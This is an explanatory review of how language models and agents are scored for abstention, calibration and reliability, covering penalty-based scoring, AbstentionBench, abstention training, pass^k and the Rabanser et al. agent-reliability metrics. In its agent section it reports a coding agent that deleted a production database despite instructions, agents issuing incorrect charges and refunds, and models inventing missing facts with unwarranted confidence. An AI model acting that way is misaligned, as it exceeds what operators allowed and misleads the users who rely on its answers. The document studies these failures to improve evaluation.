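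The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that in free text, guessing improves the score only if the model has some information about the answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains false statements.

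Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers originate in pretraining. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize for benchmarks that penalize abstaining.

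Guessing raises a model's expected score when a benchmark counts only correct answers, but this doesn't show how much benchmark scoring has shaped models. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, new scoring rules would affect training only where developers also use the benchmark as training data. Developers may still use benchmark scores to choose between finished models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a few separate tests of uncertainty are therefore not enough, and that the main accuracy tests need new scoring.

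### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost points. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, then score 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

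Suppose we give two models, L and M, a 100-question test. L gets 60 right and 40 wrong. M gets 52 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −20 |

L has the higher accuracy, but at t = 0.75 it scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, while M scores 52 − 3 × 8 = 28. L has 8 more right answers than M and 32 more wrong ones, a success rate of 20% on the extra answers, so M is better at any threshold above 0.2. At t = 0.9, even M would score higher by abstaining on every question, because only 87% of its answers are right.

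The penalty also magnifies the effect of grading errors. When a grader rejects a right answer, the model loses 1 point under accuracy scoring, 4 points at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9. If the grader wrongly rejected three of M's answers, M's score at t = 0.75 would fall from 28 to 16.

Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call these "open rubric" evaluations in the 2026 version of the work, published in *Nature*. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds to see whether the model adjusts. If the model estimates its chances of being right well, the answers it gives at t = 0.5 but withholds at t = 0.75 should be right between 50% and 75% of the time.

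To average over thresholds, it helps to rescale the score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so high thresholds don't dominate the average. This average is closely related to the Brier score. If a model has confidence *p* and answers at every threshold below *p*, its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

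∫₀ᵖ (y − t) dt = yp − p²/2 = ½[y − (p − y)²],

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is half of *y* minus the Brier score. Adding *y* fixes the flaw in Confidence Bench's scoring, which could reward a model for choosing an unlikely option. A model that honestly reports confidence *q* now expects q²/2 points, so it does best by giving its likeliest answer.

### Who sets the threshold, and what abstaining costs

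Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect its harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user. They consider it more important to state a threshold than to find the perfect one. If the threshold is unstated, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each be best for some users. Reporting scores at several thresholds lets users choose between them.

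A single threshold also treats all errors alike. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) argues that endorsing a false scientific claim, such as the benefit of a useless treatment, is usually worse than rejecting a true one. If the penalty were 9 for endorsing a false claim and 3 for rejecting a true one, a model should endorse claims only when it is more than 90% confident they are true, and reject them only when it is more than 75% confident they are false. Long replies raise another problem, because a biography with one false date and one with twenty would both count as one error.

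The opposite failure is over-abstention. A program that declines every question is useless, yet it scores 0, which beats L at t = 0.75. The two-stage test in *I-CALM* can detect over-abstention. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers given | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers kept |
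|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to admit uncertainty | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| *I-CALM* prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain gave the lowest error rate, but the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions.

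The *I-CALM* prompt gives the model a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 70%. It also includes a request for a confidence score and a list of principles such as truthfulness. On average over three models, it separated would-be errors from right answers better than other methods that answered the same share of questions. For GPT-5 mini, simply abstaining when stated confidence fell below a threshold worked slightly better.

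### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues selected 17 existing datasets from a list of 82. They made three more by removing the background information from mathematics and science problems and keeping only the final question. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and answerable ones for comparison. The reasons for abstaining include unknown answers, false premises, matters of opinion, missing facts, unclear requests and answers that may have changed since the model was trained.

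The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model decides whether each reply counts as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misclassifies abstentions and other replies at the same rate, the measured differences between models will be smaller than the real ones. For example, a model that abstains on 80% of these questions would appear to abstain on 73%, and one that abstains on 20% would appear to abstain on 27%.

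The 20 models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. They had almost perfect recall on one collection of questions with unknown answers and almost none on a medical dataset. Scaling Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects this training is meant to improve. Giving one of the models, s1.1, up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning instead of 512 raised its accuracy, while abstention stayed flat or fell. When a question left out necessary facts, the models often invented them.

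Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had some internal understanding of whether a problem could be solved but failed to abstain. One likely cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. In the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, abstention mostly improved during the early stages and got worse after reinforcement learning with such rewards.

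The comparison covers only two reasoning models, and raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without a significant loss of precision, so operators can address part of the problem by changing the prompt. Newer models should be tested separately before anyone applies the 24% figure to them.

### Factuality benchmarks in 2026

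AA-Omniscience, the factual test from the first section, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in the early results, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues with 33. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44.

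In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. Most scores fell as a result, so the new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The benchmark also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't right. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), this rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate model at the time, and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The published figures are enough to estimate the shares of right and wrong answers for four models and rescore them at a higher threshold:

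| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1 | 46% | 20% | 26 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, but someone who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident would do much better with Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column assumes that the models would give the same answers under the harsher penalty. If the prompt stated the penalty, they might abstain more often.

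The hallucination rate is a poor measure by itself because a program could achieve a low rate by declining every question. On the older questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. When it failed to give a right answer, it almost never gave a wrong one.

### Confidence in documents and in open mathematics

In the audit by Sánchez, agents searched a folder of synthetic financial and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and irrelevant ones as well in the buried condition. Each agent had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

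In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. In the buried condition, 118 of its answers were in the same range, with an average confidence of 98.4% and an accuracy of 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated in that range, with an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8% in the clean condition, and 93.5% and 88.9% in the buried condition.

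Under a penalty with t = 0.9, GPT-5.6 Sol would answer every question in the clean condition, based on its stated confidence. It would get 102 right and 21 wrong, for a score of 102 − 9 × 21 = −87, compared with 0 for abstaining on every question.

None of the six models abstained in the buried condition, but the required format included an answer and the scoring gave no credit for declining. Of the wrong answers in that condition that came with a stated confidence, 72% had a confidence of at least 80. This share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading, so it depends heavily on the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy has a standard error of about six points because there were only 41 questions, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy is about 16 points.

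In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a model's forecasts of its success before it attempted any answers. Their test used 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked them itself, under the instruction to include only those it was at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, and checked the solutions with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts without proving them.

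| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions to the 87 problems. It solved 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Always forecasting 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

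The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with limited computing time could use the forecasts to choose where to start, but not as probabilities of success. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. The successes also weren't all independent, since one argument solved two problems and another solved three.

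The design probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is. A forecaster that picks the problems that look easiest tends to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. A list chosen by mathematicians would avoid this and also show how the model behaves when its forecasts are below 50%.

The nine solutions also complicate AbstentionBench's "answer unknown" category, which would have included these conjectures. They were unsolved in August but solved by September, so a grader that still required abstention would mark a correct answer wrong. Evaluators need to recheck such questions regularly.

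### Training models to abstain

A developer can build the penalty for wrong answers into training. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring as t = 0.5. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead samples several answers and rewards the model for keeping those that agree closely in meaning and discarding the rest. This could reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently. *KARL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model the limits of its knowledge.

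Both papers summarize their results in a composite reliability score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, object that any single score has to assign a value to abstaining, so a model may score better simply because it abstains more or less often. They compare methods at the same coverage instead, and split the error rate among the answers given into three parts:

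risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the model's error rate before training and *c* is the coverage afterwards. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model got 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it answers 60 questions and abstains on 40, including 28 that it used to get wrong. Among the 60 it answers, it corrects 8 earlier mistakes and gets 2 questions wrong that it used to get right. The risk is 0.667 − 0.100 − 0.467 = 0.10, or 6 wrong answers out of 60.

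Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with filtering the original models' answers, using three models and three sets of factual questions. With semantic entropy as the filter, 84.6% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%.

This suggests training for accuracy first and filtering afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did so with a filter that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, the filtered model's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is less convincing because the filtered model did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The filter's more important benefit may be that an operator can change coverage at any time by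 moving its threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

Terven and colleagues also found better results with a separate filter, a copy of Qwen3-14B trained to predict whether the original model's answers were right. Compared with a calibrated version of the original's own P(True) score, the filter raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, too few to rule out a benefit from longer training.

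The filter did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. It beat the P(True) filter there but scored worse than a system that always abstained.

Customers who can't train a model or see its internal activity can ask another model to challenge its answers. In Sedoc, Zhang and Foster's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer while Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. The system accepted the answer only if it stayed the same under questioning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models were at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

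## Measuring agents over repeated runs

Agents are language models that use tools, such as web browsers and databases, to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so grading one attempt per task is a poor guide to how it will do in use. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. Tools can fail too, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

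### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with similar names describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs has a 0.9997 probability of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5), but only a 0.33 probability of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt. Developers also use the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to decide whether further training might make an agent's occasional successes more frequent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework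 for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what such training can achieve.

Average accuracy doesn't determine either measure. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. The first has a pass^5 of 0.33 and the second 0.80. An operator can send the second agent's hard tasks to people, but can't do this with the first. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs or on none. To compare two versions of an agent, it uses a paired test on the number of successes per task, which can detect an improvement from one success to two even if the agent still fails on some runs.

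*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which is too optimistic on average when there are few runs. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the average estimate of pass^5 from five runs is 0.48, while the true value is 0.33. The unbiased estimate from *c* successes in *n* runs is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded.

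The estimate of pass^*k* from *n* runs is noisy when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Using many more runs than *k*, or averaging the estimate over many tasks, reduces the noise.

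According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers often report only pass@1, based on a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. That study used ten runs on each of 500 tasks.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess safety-critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

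| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
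| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on rephrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC of stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
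| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity on tasks with a violation |

The order of an agent's actions can matter even when the outcome is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after, an interruption will leave a different problem depending on the order. The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit if a change raises its accuracy.

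Outcome consistency compares the variance of a task's results, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, 1/4:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

| Task solved on | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% of runs | 1 |
| 50% of runs | 0 |
| 80% of runs | 0.36 |
| 100% of runs | 1 |

A task that the agent never solves therefore gets the highest consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because accuracy already measures how often the agent fails. They want consistency to measure whether it fails on the same tasks in every run. Developers can investigate those tasks, and operators can assign them to people.

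The formula corrects an error in the February 2026 preprint that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those figures are now out of date. After the correction, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages of 0.55 to 0.87. The corrected score is still somewhat too high, because a few runs can agree by luck. With five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time scores 0.20 on average instead of 0, and one that it solves 80% of the time scores 0.49 instead of 0.36.

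Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, because an agent that fails nearly every task can't vary much between runs. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, Claude 3 Haiku had 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and a consistency of only 0.60. The lowest possible consistency is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy, compared with 0.07 at 62.8%.

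A fairer comparison uses the probability that two runs of the same task disagree. Estimated from the scores on five runs per task, this probability is about 10% for Claude 3 Haiku and 25% for GPT-5.5. If each model's successes had been spread randomly over the tasks, it would have been 22% and 47%. Runs of both models therefore disagreed roughly half as often as expected by chance, and GPT-5.5 was only slightly less consistent by this standard.

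### How the study tested agents

The final version of the study, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

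Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero for models that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Reasoning models kept their default settings, which may explain part of any difference in consistency between them and other models.

The robustness tests used five versions of each instruction, which GPT-4o rewrote with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The testing software also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls, and separately changed date formats and parameter names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

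### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcomes, actions and resources each contribute a third of consistency, and the Brier metric alone determines predictability. The tracker's averages for the oldest model in the study and one of the newest show what changed:

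| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Safety (not in the average) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. On τ-bench, for instance, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its page for GPT-5.5.

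The different starting points exaggerate the gap between the 54-point gain in accuracy and the 15-point gain in reliability. Reliability started at 0.69, so it had less room to rise. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by about 65% of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability by about 48%. Claude 3 Haiku is also a small model and GPT-5.5 a flagship, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of time.

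Nearly all of the increase in reliability came from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a Brier metric equal to its accuracy, so it would seem to become more reliable just by solving more tasks. The average therefore doesn't separate reliability from capability as cleanly as intended, and the individual metrics are more informative.

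Calibration improved clearly in newer models, but their ability to tell successes from failures improved less. The most accurate agent had an average AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. On τ-bench, abstaining on low-confidence tasks hardly helped most models. Across repeated runs, agents chose similar types of action but often in a different order. Consistency scores were 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of action types and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

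Rephrasing instructions lowered agents' accuracy more than most technical faults did. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA had a prompt robustness of 0.77, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, rewording lowered accuracy less for most of the leading models, perhaps because the limited set of possible actions makes instructions harder to misunderstand.

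### Why safety is not in the average

The safety score subtracts expected harm from 1:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Low-, medium- and high-severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the most severe violation in each task counts. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke a rule on 64% of tasks with an average severity of 0.70, for a safety score of 0.55. GPT-5.2 broke one on about 5% of tasks and scored 0.97. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models.

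Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of overall reliability because averaging can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and deletes a customer database on ten of them. Its safety score is 0.99, and averaging that with three other scores would make the deletions even harder to notice. The safety score alone can also hide them, since an agent with 40 minor violations in 1,000 tasks would also score 0.99. An evaluator should report the number of severe violations separately and describe each one.

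### How far to trust the numbers

The 26 τ-bench tasks are a very small sample, and five runs of a task can't replace new tasks. If the result of one task changed in every run, τ-bench accuracy would move by almost four points. The tracker weights the two benchmarks equally, so each τ-bench task counts more than six times as much as a GAIA task.

The fault test may also be too easy. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If 20% of calls are faulty, only 2.1% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return a fault to the agent, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent could cope with a real outage.

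Automatic paraphrases can change a task's difficulty. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent a step. People need to check samples of both the paraphrases and GPT-4o's safety judgments. The paper acknowledges that a model used as a judge has its own reliability problems.

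Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. The study used one scaffold per benchmark. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a scaffold that used Claude Code, although corrected grading also contributed to the improvement. In the reliability study, the original GAIA scaffold lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task with an .xlsx file, and these repeated failures were scored as perfectly consistent outcomes. The scaffold also let agents find some answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

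The choice of weights is also subjective, as the authors accept. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same metrics but computes no overall score. It requires evaluators to set a minimum for each metric before testing.

### Other evidence on the gap

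Later results suggest that reliability varies with the task as much as with the model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either all three times or never. Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on that group than on a second one, while GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the second. On a third group, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they solved all three times, and their failures tended to recur, so running the same agent again would do little to fix them.

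In their summary of the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues note that agents' reliability, though improving more slowly than their accuracy, would still reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the previous one. They also argue that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

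Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, agree that average accuracy can't establish reliability, but they don't think behavioural scores alone can either. They say a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use. If the model, prompt or tools change, the operator has to test the affected parts again. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics don't estimate a failure rate in this engineering sense, and describe them as a first step while researchers work out what counts as failure for an agent.

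An operator who adds a second agent to check the first still needs to run such tests, and also has to measure how often the two agents fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often did. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, both will fail on 1% of tasks if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they always fail on the same ones.

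## Combining many tests into one suite

No single test covers every way a model can fail, so evaluators combine several into a suite. They then have to keep the results comparable and decide how to turn dozens of numbers into a judgment about the model.

### Designing the suite

The evaluator can start from the operator's decisions and choose one main test for each. Suppose a wildlife survey uses a model to name the animals in photographs. The survey team has to decide which labels to record without a human check, how to handle species missing from the model's list, and whether to use the model at new camera sites. The matching tests are selective risk at the chosen threshold, detection of unknown classes, and accuracy and log loss on photographs from new sites. The evaluator can drop any test whose result wouldn't change a decision.

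Each test needs several datasets, because one may be unusually easy. Large Plex's AUROC in its five open-set comparisons ranged from 0.831 to 0.997 and averaged 0.942, with a standard error of about 0.03 based on the spread between datasets. Comparing two models on the same datasets is more precise. Plex beat the unmodified model in all five comparisons, by 0.007 on average, with a standard error of about 0.004. Three of the comparisons share CIFAR-100, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

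All the figures should describe the same system. Temperature scaling can lower ECE, and training on outliers can improve their detection but lower accuracy. A report that takes the best figure from each version presents a combination of results that no single version achieves. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the model's probabilities for every test input once and computing each measure from that file. If the finished system will use temperature scaling, every test should use it too.

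The evaluator also has to choose the training settings, temperature and threshold without the shifted test data. In the retina study, using just 733 scans from India to choose settings changed the results. If the operator will have some local data, the evaluator can also report a result that uses it, labelled as such.

Every measurement needs a confidence interval. Resampling the test inputs gives one, but scans of the same patient or photographs from the same camera must be resampled together because their errors are related. If results vary between training runs, the evaluator also needs several runs. Band and colleagues used at least six random seeds for each method. Even correct 95% intervals miss the true value one time in twenty, so in a suite with 139 measurements, about seven intervals should miss. A single surprising result is therefore worth checking on new data before acting on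 it.

### Plex's pipeline

Tran and colleagues ran their suite in three steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The vision models learned from ImageNet-21K or from up to 4 billion JFT images. For language, the team started from published versions of T5, a text model pretrained on English web pages.
2. **Fine-tuning and adaptation.** The team adapted the models to 14 datasets, 11 of images and 3 of text.
3. **Evaluation.** They tested the models on held-out data from the same sources and on 26 out-of-distribution datasets, 19 of images and 7 of text.

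The vision models came in three sizes, with about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. The language models had 77, 250 and 880 million.

The team didn't customize the models for individual tests, but fine-tuning produces a separate model for each dataset. The ImageNet version and the retina version share their pretraining, and a hospital would use only the retina version. The suite therefore measures how good a pretrained model is as a starting point, and the hospital still has to test its own version.

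Tran and Lakshminarayanan report that the code is public as part of a collection called Uncertainty Baselines. The team also released the models it trained on public data, so outsiders can repeat part of the study.

### HELM and later suites

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a Stanford University suite used to test 30 language models from 12 organizations. Each HELM scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarizing news in English. On 16 core scenarios, the team measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency where possible, covering 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. They used another 26 scenarios to examine specific topics such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation.

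Many earlier benchmarks measured accuracy on one dataset and a property such as toxicity on another. HELM measures both on the same scenario, so readers can see tradeoffs between them. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the 530-billion-parameter model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%. When HELM altered the inputs to test robustness, the model's accuracy fell to 38.9%.

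HELM also made models easier to compare. Published results had covered an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios per model, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts with five examples, because changes in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. They acknowledge that the same prompt may still suit some models better than others.

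The study's breadth required 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models, and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. An operator with one application can run far fewer tests and spend more on labelling its own data.

HELM's core scenarios were all in English, but its developer, Stanford CRFM, later added a leaderboard for Arabic. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes VHELM, an extension for vision-language models that scores them by how often they win against GPT-4V. This win rate measures relative quality but not calibration.

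| Suite | Models | Measures besides accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex | Vision, language | Calibration, selective prediction, unknown classes, label uncertainty, shift, adaptation | Code and some models are public |
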